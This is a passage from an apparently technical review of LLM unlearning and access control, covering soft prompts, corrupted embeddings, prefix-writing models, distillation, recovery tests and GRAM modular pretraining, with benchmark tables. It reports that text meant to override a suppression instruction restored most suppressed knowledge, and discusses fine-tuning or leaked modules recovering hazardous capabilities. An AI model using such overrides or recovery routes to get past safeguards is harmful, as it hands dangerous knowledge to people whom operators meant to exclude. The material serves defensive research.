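Like the adapters in *LUNE*, a prefix can also suppress knowledge that the frozen weights contain. Bhaila, Van and Wu (2024), in *Soft Prompting for Unlearning in Large Language Models*, trained soft prompts to do this. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on a dataset until it had almost memorised it, froze the result, and then trained a prompt of 10 to 50 positions with the loss

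$$
\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_f+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_r+\beta\,\mathcal{L}_{kl}
$$

The term $\mathcal{L}_f$ rewards generic answers such as "unknown" on the examples to be forgotten. On all other examples, $\mathcal{L}_r$ rewards correct answers and $\mathcal{L}_{kl}$ penalises changes in the model's probabilities. The three datasets were film reviews, Yelp reviews, and science questions mixed with questions on hazardous biology from WMDP, a benchmark of knowledge people could misuse. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

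| Examples to be forgotten | Llama 2 before fine-tuning | Fine-tuned, no prompt | Fine-tuned, with prompt | Other examples, with prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews of selected people's work | 31.8 | 99.7 | 13.0 | 99.2 |
| Selected groups of Yelp reviews | 89.3 | 99.5 | 55.0 | 89.7 |
| Hazardous biology | 26.8 | 98.1 | 5.4 | 99.4 |

The prompt lowered accuracy on the chosen examples and mostly preserved it on the rest, although accuracy on the other Yelp reviews fell by almost ten points. But the prompted model does not behave like one that never saw the data. Before fine-tuning, Llama 2 got 26.8 per cent on the biology questions, close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four options. With the prompt it got 5.4 per cent, because it had learned to give generic answers that are always wrong. On Yelp, Llama 2 already judged 89 per cent of the reviews correctly before fine-tuning,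 so exact removal should leave a score near that. The prompt lowered its score to 55 per cent and so damaged a general ability to judge reviews.

Training took about 1,020 GPU-seconds per pass over the film reviews, or less than three hours for ten passes. That is about as long as fine-tuning on the same data. (Bhaila and colleagues count 1.19 million trained parameters for a prompt of 30 positions, but 30 embeddings of 4,096 numbers come to only 122,880.)

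#### Corrupting the query

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts*, add nothing in front of the query and damage the query instead. A separate classifier estimates the probability $p_C$ that a query concerns the topic to be forgotten. If *e* stands for the query's embeddings, $\tilde h$ for the frozen model and $\tau$ for a threshold, the answer is

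$$
\hat y=\begin{cases}\tilde h(\mathrm{Corrupt}(e;\sigma)) & \text{if } p_C\ge\tau\\ \tilde h(e) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}
$$

The corruption changes only the first number in each token's embedding. The researchers tune its strength, $\sigma$, so that the model performs like one without the knowledge. On Zephyr 7B, accuracy on hazardous biology fell from 64.2 to 24.7 per cent, close to guessing. Accuracy on MMLU, the general-knowledge test, stayed at 58.9 per cent because the classifier passed those questions on unchanged. The same setting worked on a model with 236 billion parameters, reducing biology accuracy from 76.5 to 23.2 per cent.

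These outputs are closer than a soft prompt's generic answers to those of a model without the knowledge. But Liu and colleagues claim only "weak unlearning", which concerns the model's outputs, and they assume that users cannot access the weights. The classifier is a further problem when the topic is a person, because they trained it for such tasks on all the data to be forgotten. The operator would therefore have a second model that depends on that data.

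#### A small model that writes the prefix

Both of these methods need access to the model's embeddings. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *CAP*, need only the ability to send it text. They trained Qwen3 0.6B, a small language model, to write a short prefix of ordinary words for each query. Training works by trial and error:

1. The small model writes several prefixes for a query, some meant to suppress the answer and some meant to preserve it.
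2. The frozen model, in this case Llama 2 7B, answers the query with each prefix in front of it.
3. A reward favours wrong or evasive answers on the topics to be forgotten and correct answers on everything else. It also favours prefixes close to a target length.
4. The small model adjusts its weights to earn more reward, while the frozen model stays the same.

The prefixes also worked on commercial models. On GPT-4.1, accuracy fell from 88.8 to 35.9 per cent on hazardous biology, from 74.0 to 37.8 on chemistry and from 66.5 to 29.1 on cybersecurity. Accuracy on general knowledge fell only from 84.7 to 80.6. Accuracy on all three hazardous topics remained above the 25 per cent expected from guessing, so the suppression was incomplete.

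On Zephyr 7B, corrupted embeddings still beat CAP on five of six scores, but the comparison of general knowledge is doubtful. The table lists 54.1 per cent for the unmodified model and 58.9 with corrupted embeddings, although that method is not supposed to affect answers to ordinary questions. Liu and colleagues had reported 58.9 for the model both with and without their method, so the figure probably comes from their paper and a different test set-up.

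Wang and colleagues present it as an advantage that the operator can restore all the knowledge by removing the small model. Removing it does restore the knowledge, since the frozen weights never change, and this is useful if a restriction is temporary. But they also recommend the method for complying with the right to be forgotten. That is hard to reconcile with reversibility, because the system could again produce data that a person had asked to have erased if the small model were removed.

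#### Why DUET moves the instruction into the weights

*DUET* (Zhong, Yang and Zhu, 2026) measured how easily this kind of suppression can be undone. Its "prefix" is a written instruction that tells Llama 3.2 3B to respond as if it had never known the Harry Potter books. The scores below are ROUGE-L against the correct answer. The 100 questions come from the MUSE benchmark, and Zhong and colleagues expanded them to 500. Low scores on these questions mean the suppression works. The last column covers unrelated questions, where higher is better.

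| Model | 100 MUSE questions | Expanded set of 500 | Same 500, with an attempt to override | Unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 32.13 | 39.99 | 40.59 | 84.29 |
| With the instruction | 2.18 | 4.52 | 37.62 | 80.09 |
| Distilled | 4.27 | 5.98 | 7.27 | 78.33 |

The instruction suppressed almost everything until the researchers added text meant to override it. That text restored about 93 per cent of the lost score on the 500 questions.

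Zhong and colleagues therefore distil the instruction into the weights. One copy of the model, the teacher, receives each question with the instruction, while another copy, the student, receives only the question. Training changes the student's weights until its scores for the most likely next tokens match the teacher's. Cartridge training applies the same method to a document instead of an instruction, but changes only a prefix. Training the student required only 100 questions about the books, plus some unrelated ones, and its score barely changed when the researchers tried again to override the instruction.

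Distillation gives up the frozen model and its simple off switch, and it doesn't establish whether the knowledge is gone. The student learns to refuse because the teacher mostly refuses. A refusal shares few words with the correct answer, whatever the weights contain. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that surface responses cannot show whether the knowledge has been removed.

### How the two designs fail

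If an operator loses a prefix that supplies a capability, the service withholds the capability. If the operator loses a prefix that suppresses knowledge, the service gives the knowledge out again. The same accident therefore has opposite effects:

| What happens | The prefix supplies patient records | The prefix suppresses a topic |
|---|---|---|
| The server fails to load the prefix | The model cannot answer from the records | The model answers questions on the topic |
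| The router misses a relevant query | The user gets a poor answer | The user gets the suppressed knowledge |
| Somebody copies the base weights | The copy contains no records | The copy contains the suppressed knowledge |
| Somebody copies the prefix file | The records may leak | The file alone gives away little of the topic |

The failures also differ in how soon the operator hears about them. A doctor who gets no answer about a patient will complain, but a user who gets a good answer on a suppressed topic has no reason to report it and may not know that the operator meant to suppress it. A server that relies on suppression should therefore refuse all queries when the prefix fails to load. The operator should also test it regularly with questions on the suppressed topic. The tests should cover every input length the service allows, since a prefix's share of attention tends to shrink as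 the input grows.

Supplying a capability through a prefix is the safer design only if the base model lacks that capability. If the prefix only steers the model toward something it can already do, deleting the prefix keeps the capability from people who rely on the service, but someone with the weights can rebuild the prefix. If the knowledge is already in the weights, the operator can only suppress it, change the weights, or start from a different base model.

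### Testing for latent capability

An ordinary behavioral test asks the model questions as a user would and counts the correct answers, which measures how readily the model produces them. A test for latent capability checks whether the model could produce the answers if somebody made a serious effort to get them. Hong, Yu and colleagues note in *Intrinsic Evaluation of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* that most evaluations of unlearning are behavioral and do not check what remains in the parameters.

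The difficulty is that effort can teach the model the answers. If a tester trains a model on the questions and it then answers them, nobody can tell whether it remembered or learned. Deeb and Roger avoid this by splitting the facts:

1. Choose facts that are independent, so that knowing some of them does not help with guessing the others.
2. Apply the unlearning method to all of them.
3. Give the tester four fifths of the facts, to use in further training.
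4. Measure accuracy on the remaining fifth, which the tester has never seen.

If the model answers the unseen questions correctly, the answers must have been in the weights. The result is a ratio:

$$
\text{recovery rate}=\frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model on unseen facts, after the test}}{\text{accuracy of the original model on unseen facts, after the test}}
$$

Researchers tested three unlearning methods on Llama 3 8B. For facts learned in pretraining, such as the years of historical events, the recovery rate was at least 88 per cent with every method. Most of the knowledge had been hidden rather than removed, although two of the methods had appeared to work well when the model was asked ordinary questions.

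The result was different for facts that the model had learned in later fine-tuning. For randomly generated birthdays, the recovery rate was below 35 per cent with two of the three methods but stayed high with the other. In the first version of this experiment, unlearning had seemed not to remove the birthdays, because some names appeared with two different ones. *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM* describes the correction, after which unlearning did seem to remove them. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes that are easy to reverse. They used only one dataset of this kind, but the result is a reason not to judge unlearning by how well it removes recently added facts.

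Deeb and Roger also checked that the test can recover knowledge that is hidden but still in the model. They taught a model birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then trained only the second half to hide some of those birthdays. Accuracy on the hidden birthdays dropped to 35 per cent, and the test raised it to 83 per cent. A low recovery rate still does not prove removal, because each fact might be hidden in a separate way that the test does not undo.

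#### When the test teaches the answers

In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue that many tests of this sort re-teach the model. They wrote multiple-choice questions about 200 invented authors and trained Phi-1.5 on some of the questions. The model came out before these authors were invented, so its original training data could not have included them. Its accuracy on the questions it had not seen still improved significantly, so the questions must share patterns that help with guessing.

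This objection is much weaker against the birthdays experiment. Deeb and Roger gave the same training to a model that had never seen the birthdays, and it reached at most 31.2 per cent. This control is harder to run for historical events because every pretrained model has read about them. The training may have retaught the model some of the dates it recovered, but probably not many, since the year of one event reveals little about the year of another.

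Feng and colleagues make a similar point about tests that search for a helpful input without changing the weights. An input of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can carry about 100 × log₂ 32,000 ≈ 1,500 bits. Specifying the correct answers to 55 per cent of 1,300 four-option questions takes 1,300 × 2 × 0.55 = 1,430 bits, so the input could in principle contain all the answers that the model appeared to recover. However, 1,500 bits is an upper limit, and the search used fewer than ten questions. The calculation is therefore a reason for doubt, but it doesn't show that any answers came from the input.

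The doubt is far more serious for trained prefixes. A five-position prefix for GPT-2 Medium has 245,760 numbers, or about 3.9 million bits at two bytes each. If a tester rebuilds a deleted prefix and the model then does well on the training questions, the rebuilt prefix may have stored the answers. Feng and colleagues recommend that tests put as little new information into the model as possible. For prefixes, this means using few positions and few examples, and scoring the model only on questions not used in training.

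They also recommend testing the model in the way people will use it. One search restored nearly all of a model's accuracy when the tester read off the most probable option letter, but barely improved it when the model had to write out its answer. But Pal (2025), in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, found that multiple-choice tests often overstate the success of unlearning because they ignore what the model writes.

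The best comparison would be with a model trained from scratch without the knowledge. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, calls this infeasible for modern language models and notes that evaluations rely on indirect measures instead. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* inspects the weights of a two-layer network directly, but large models are still too hard to interpret.

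Splitting the facts into two groups would be a good way to test what remains in the base model after a cartridge is deleted. The operator could train a new prefix on four fifths of the patients' details and ask the model about the rest. If it did better on these than a model that had certainly never been trained on the records, the records were probably in the base model's pretraining data, and deleting the cartridge would not have removed that information.

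The method does not suit skills. Deeb and Roger give the example of programming, which doesn't divide into independent parts, and neither does summarising. To measure how much of a skill is latent, an operator would have to train the same small prefix on two models, one of which had never learned the skill, and compare how many examples each needed.

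## Base models trained without the capability

Deleting a prefix does not remove a capability that the base model acquired in pretraining. A developer can avoid this problem by leaving the relevant documents out of pretraining and using them only to train a module. Without the module, the model has only what it learned from the other documents.

Developers can keep a capability out of a base model by removing the relevant material from its pretraining data, which is called data filtering. Someone who fine-tunes a filtered model to restore the capability needs to teach the model the subject, because it has no hidden knowledge to uncover. Filtering must happen before pretraining, so an operator who starts from a finished model has to find one that someone else has filtered.

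Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, apply the idea to knowledge that is useful to some people but dangerous for others to have. They use the term "capability profile" for the set of capabilities a user should get. A virology laboratory might get general knowledge plus virology, a security firm might get general knowledge plus cybersecurity, and everyone else might get only general knowledge. With four sensitive domains there are 2⁴ = 16 possible profiles, and filtering alone would need a separate pretraining run for each.

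### How GRAM divides the weights

Roland and colleagues' method, GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), trains the base model and its modules in one run. In every layer, a large feed-forward network serves as the core, and each sensitive domain has a smaller network beside it. The layer adds up their outputs:

$$
h_{\text{out}}=E_1(h_{\text{in}})+\sum_{i=2}^{N}m_i\,E_i(h_{\text{in}})
$$

Here $E_1$ is the core network, and $m_i$ is 1 if module *i* is on and 0 if it is off. The label on the data determines which module is on during training, and the operator decides afterwards, so there is no learned router.

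The label also determines which weights a batch of data can update, which is called "gradient routing". The main experiment used the following rules, where "virology" stands for any of the four domains and "core" covers everything the domains share, including attention and the embeddings.

| Batch | How often | Active parts | Parts that training changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| General data | 80% of general batches | Core | Core |
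| General data | 20% of general batches | Core and one random module | Core and that module |
| Virology | Half of virology batches | Core and virology module | Core and virology module |
| Virology | The other half | Core and virology module | Virology module only |

Running randomly chosen modules on general data trains the core to work with and without them. Letting some virology batches change the core improves the knowledge that all domains share, but those changes remain in the core after the virology module is removed, so the removal is not exact.

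A developer would have to set that share to zero and also keep the virology module off during general batches. When the module is on, the core's gradient depends on the module's output, which in turn depends on the virology papers. Neither step is needed with a base model trained only on general data. Deleting a LoRA adapter or a prefix trained on top of it is exact, provided that the filter caught every relevant document.

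### Measuring removal in training steps

Roland and colleagues measure how well a model predicts text from each domain. A raw difference in loss, the size of the prediction error, is hard to interpret because late improvements take far more training than early ones. They therefore convert each loss into training steps of a baseline, an ordinary model trained on all the data. If $s(\ell)$ is the number of steps the baseline needs to reach loss $\ell$, the compute ratio of a model is

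$$
\mathrm{CR}=\frac{s(\ell_{\text{model}})}{s(\ell_{\text{baseline}})}
$$

Suppose the baseline's loss on virology papers after *s* steps is $10\,s^{-0.1}$. After all 10,000 steps, its loss is 3.98. A model without its virology module has a loss of 4.19, which the baseline reached at step 6,000, so the compute ratio is 0.6. The model's loss is only 5 per cent higher than the baseline's final loss, but the baseline needed the last 40 per cent of its training to close that gap.

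Even a model trained without any virology text scores well above zero, because general text teaches grammar and common vocabulary, which help to predict any paper. A ratio of 0.6 therefore does not mean that the model keeps 60 per cent of its ability in virology. The right target for removal is the filtered model's ratio.

### A trial on children's stories

The small-scale trial used two million computer-generated children's stories on 48 topics. Four topics, including alien encounters and deadlines, stood in for sensitive domains. The table gives compute ratios for models with about 26 million parameters. For the last column, the researchers fine-tuned each model on 128 passages from each removed topic.

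| Method | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering, separate models | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| LoRA adapters on a filtered base | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt unlearning | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

MaxEnt takes a finished model and trains it to be as uncertain as possible about the removed topic. Fine-tuning undid almost all of this. GRAM stayed within about two points of filtering throughout. LoRA's low score on removed topics is less impressive because it also scored low on general stories. All the methods except filtering had the same training budget, so time spent on adapters left less time for training the base model.

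One story opens with a boy who hears a strange whirring outside his home. With the alien module on, GRAM continued the story with a small glowing alien. With the module off, it wrote about tiny robots working in the fields, a sensible continuation for a model that lacks knowledge of the genre.

The trial also varied the share of sensitive-data batches that could change the core. As this share rose from none to all, the ratio for general stories improved from 0.90 to 0.97, but the ratio for removed topics rose from 0.69 to 0.89. The main experiment used a share of one half as a compromise between these two effects.

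### The 800-million-parameter experiment

The main experiment used 16 billion tokens of educational web pages, program code and general research papers as core data. Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp had about 40 million tokens each. Lisp stood in for a company's private code. The general papers went through the same processing as the specialised ones, so that a model could not score well on virology just by learning what a research paper looks like.

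Each GRAM module and each LoRA adapter had 49.2 million parameters. Roland and colleagues trained the adapters on a frozen base model whose training data was only core data. For filtering, they trained five models, one on core data alone and four on core data plus one domain, which took five times the baseline's training compute. GRAM took no more compute than a single training run, and neither did the adapters and their base combined.

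GRAM and the LoRA adapters both produced results close to those of filtering, whether on core data, kept domains or removed domains. With its virology module on, GRAM reached a compute ratio of about 0.98 on virology, and the virology adapter reached 0.95. MaxEnt again looked successful until the researchers fine-tuned the model on the removed domain.

That fine-tuning used about half a million tokens per domain, or 1.3 per cent of the amount used to train the baseline. This is a weak attack, and Roland and colleagues expect more data to partly restore the capability even in a filtered model.

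### Growth from 50 million to 5 billion parameters

Roland and colleagues repeated the comparison of GRAM and LoRA with one filtered model, trained on core data and virology, at seven model sizes, increasing the training data with model size. As the models grew, the filtered model fell further behind the baseline on the omitted domains but kept up on the others. GRAM and LoRA followed the same pattern. A likely reason is that a small baseline gains mostly general language skills from any text, while a larger one also learns specialised content that a filtered model cannot learn from its remaining data.

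Resistance to fine-tuning also improved with model size, but some of the improvement must come from keeping the attack the same size. The attack used half a million tokens on every model, which is about 22 per cent of one domain's data at 50 million parameters and 0.2 per cent at 5 billion. A serious attacker of a large model would probably use more text.

The two largest sizes had one run each. At 5 billion parameters, GRAM's virology score jumped above the trend. Roland and colleagues attribute the jump to changing how they combined gradients without adjusting how often the model saw specialised data, so it is weak evidence about the effect of scale.

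### Several modules at once

The four GRAM modules were never all active together during training, but turning them all on did not reduce any module's performance. Adding all four LoRA adapters together made the model worse in every category. An operator could therefore serve all 16 profiles from one GRAM model, but the LoRA adapters are reliable only one at a time. Training a separate adapter for every combination would require 15 adapters instead of four.

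The adapters resemble cartridges trained in isolation, which also interfered with each other when loaded together. GRAM's core was exposed to each module during general training, which may have made it less prone to such interference, but Roland and colleagues say they have no clear explanation. In another test, they built GRAM's modules as LoRA adapters and the separately trained adapters as small feed-forward networks. Retention and removal depended on the training method and hardly at all on the module's architecture, but they did not report whether the same holds for loading several modules at once.

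### When labels are missing

Filtering depends on accurate labels. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, cite a classifier for hazardous biology that finds 98 per cent of the relevant documents, but only 44 per cent of the documents it flags are relevant. Filtering with it removes more than 8 per cent of the training data. A more lenient filter would keep more useful text, but also more hazardous text.

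Roland and colleagues trained 400-million-parameter models with the labels hidden on half the training data. Filtering and LoRA treated unlabelled text as general, so half of the specialised text went into the base model. GRAM let unlabelled text change the core and all the modules. On the sensitive domains, where a lower compute ratio is better, GRAM's ratio was 0.60 with every module removed, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and LoRA. On general data, GRAM's ratio was 0.96, slightly below filtering's 0.99.

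The cause is probably an effect called absorption. Once labelled virology papers have made the virology module good at virology, much of the change from unlabelled ones happens there too. Shilov and colleagues measured something similar in a related method. They trained a model on English and Spanish stories, aiming to remove its ability in Spanish afterwards. The training data included 144 million tokens of unlabelled Spanish. After the removal, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it, less than 1 per cent as many.

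They also removed biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. Fine-tuning it back to the level of an unfiltered model took 92 million tokens of biology, as many as for a model trained with a strict filter that also excluded medicine, chemistry and the environment. After RMU, which removes knowledge from a model that has already been trained, 13 million were enough. Their method needed about 5 per cent more training compute to reach the same general performance.

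A filtered base model gives a guarantee that GRAM cannot give, but only if the labels are complete. When many labels are missing, GRAM removes more of the capability in practice than filtering does.

### Removing one article out of six million

A module for every domain is practical for four or twenty domains, but not for millions of sources. The concurrent paper *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026) treats each of about six million Wikipedia articles as a source. Every layer of its billion-parameter model has 500 shared neurons (units of the feed-forward network) and a pool of 8,000 "sink" neurons. Each article uses the shared neurons and its own fixed set of 100 sinks, which a random-number generator derives from the article's title.

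Facts found only in one article tend to be stored in that article's sinks, even though the model isn't told which facts belong where. This happens because the shared neurons receive conflicting updates from every article, while an article's sinks receive far fewer. To unlearn an article, the researchers ran the model with the sinks of the most similar other article. Facts unique to the unlearned article then mostly disappeared, while facts that other articles also contain survived, much as in a model retrained without the article.

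In a second experiment, the researchers trained a model on web text and the Harry Potter books, then switched off the books' sinks. When they fine-tuned it on part of the books, its predictions of the rest improved no faster than those of a model that had never seen the books. A standard unlearning method failed this test within ten training steps.

Switching off an article's sinks disables the article but leaves its weights in the model, so anyone with the weights, the generator and the title could switch the sinks on again. Ghosal and colleagues suggest setting an article's sinks to zero to remove it permanently. But six million articles share 8,000 sinks, and each article uses 100, so about 75,000 articles use each sink. Zeroing one article's sinks would remove an average of 1.25 sinks from every other article, and after 55 such deletions the remaining articles would have lost about half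 of theirs. The experiments did not test a series of permanent deletions, but this arithmetic suggests that the design is much better for withholding articles than for destroying them.

### Could a prefix hold a whole domain?

Neither GRAM nor Ghosal and colleagues' method uses prefixes. The closest evidence comes from LoRA adapters trained on a core-only base, which had never seen the domain. Like prefixes, these adapters are trained after pretraining, while the model stays frozen. Their success shows that a module can supply most of what a model would have learned from 40 million tokens of specialised pretraining.

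A prefix of the same size, 49.2 million numbers, would be longer than the model's whole context of 1,024 tokens. The 800-million-parameter model has 24 layers, and each prefix position stores a 400-number key and a 400-number value in every layer. One position therefore has 24 × 2 × 400 = 19,200 numbers, so the prefix would fill about 2,560 positions. Cartridges of up to 8,192 positions exist, but for models with much longer contexts.

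The amount of material is also much larger than in any cartridge experiment described so far, with over 80 times as many tokens in a single domain as in the Kalamang textbook. The base model in the Kalamang experiment could already use a grammar book, but a model that has never read virology may understand much less of a virology paper. A prefix also has no parameters in the feed-forward layers, where the LoRA adapters acted and where, according to research that Ghosal and colleagues cite, transformers store much of their factual knowledge.

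Roland and colleagues warn that their small datasets and single pass over the data favoured LoRA. With more data, adapters may run out of capacity, and a prefix short enough to be practical would probably run out sooner. For now, adding a prefix to a filtered base seems a reasonable way to supply a manual or a set of records, but it is unproven for a field of science. A direct test would train prefixes of increasing length on the same core-only base and compare their compute ratios with the adapters'.

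### What the loss figures leave open

Some capabilities overlap too much to separate. Making a vaccine requires some of the same knowledge as making a biological weapon, and no training method can both include a fact in the core and exclude it. Filtering neighbouring subjects strictly removes more of the danger, but it also removes medicine and chemistry that ordinary users need.

All of GRAM's results measure how well models predict text. Models that predict text better usually perform better on tasks, but Roland and colleagues did not test whether a model without the virology module could still help someone with a dangerous experiment. A capable model might also infer some of what it was never taught. Ghosal and colleagues found that a model retrained without a particular article could still predict some facts that appeared only in that article.

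The models had not gone through post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. If a developer post-trains a model on example answers about virology and lets the core change, the core can learn virology regardless of what the developer did in pretraining. No one has shown that the trend continues beyond 5 billion parameters. Anthropic, which took part in the research, calls the results preliminary. It has not applied GRAM to any production model and is not sure it ever will.

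### Hosted services and published weights

In a hosted service, users send queries and the operator keeps the weights. One copy of the model can serve everyone, with the virology module on only for users whose need the operator has checked. A cleverly worded request cannot use the module while it is off, but can still draw out whatever the core knows. Users can also paste virology papers into the prompt, and Shilov and colleagues expect their method to be as vulnerable to this as filtering is. The operator can give partial access by multiplying a GRAM module's output by a number between 0 and 1, which adjusts the capability gradually without affecting general performance.

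In an open-weight release, the developer removes the modules and publishes the rest of the model for anyone to download. Permission checks no longer apply after that, so protection depends on how much data and computing power someone would need to teach the capability again. Whether the core was ever trained on the sensitive text therefore matters more than it does in a hosted service.

AE Studio (2026), whose researchers led the GRAM project, promotes GRAM for such releases. It reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cited the work in July as potentially useful for making open-weight models safer. Judd Rosenblatt, AE Studio's chief executive and a co-author of the research, argues that nobody can extract dangerous knowledge from weights that never encoded it. This is true of a perfectly filtered model, but GRAM's training updated the core on half of the sensitive batches.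 The attack that the core withstood also used only half a million tokens per domain.

A developer who publishes the core also has to keep the modules secret for as long as people use the core. At two bytes per parameter, the virology module of the 800-million-parameter model is a file of about 98 megabytes. Because the module fits the published core, one leaked copy would give everyone who had downloaded the core the full capability without any training. A leaked prefix made for a published base would do the same, and the developer could not recall either file.
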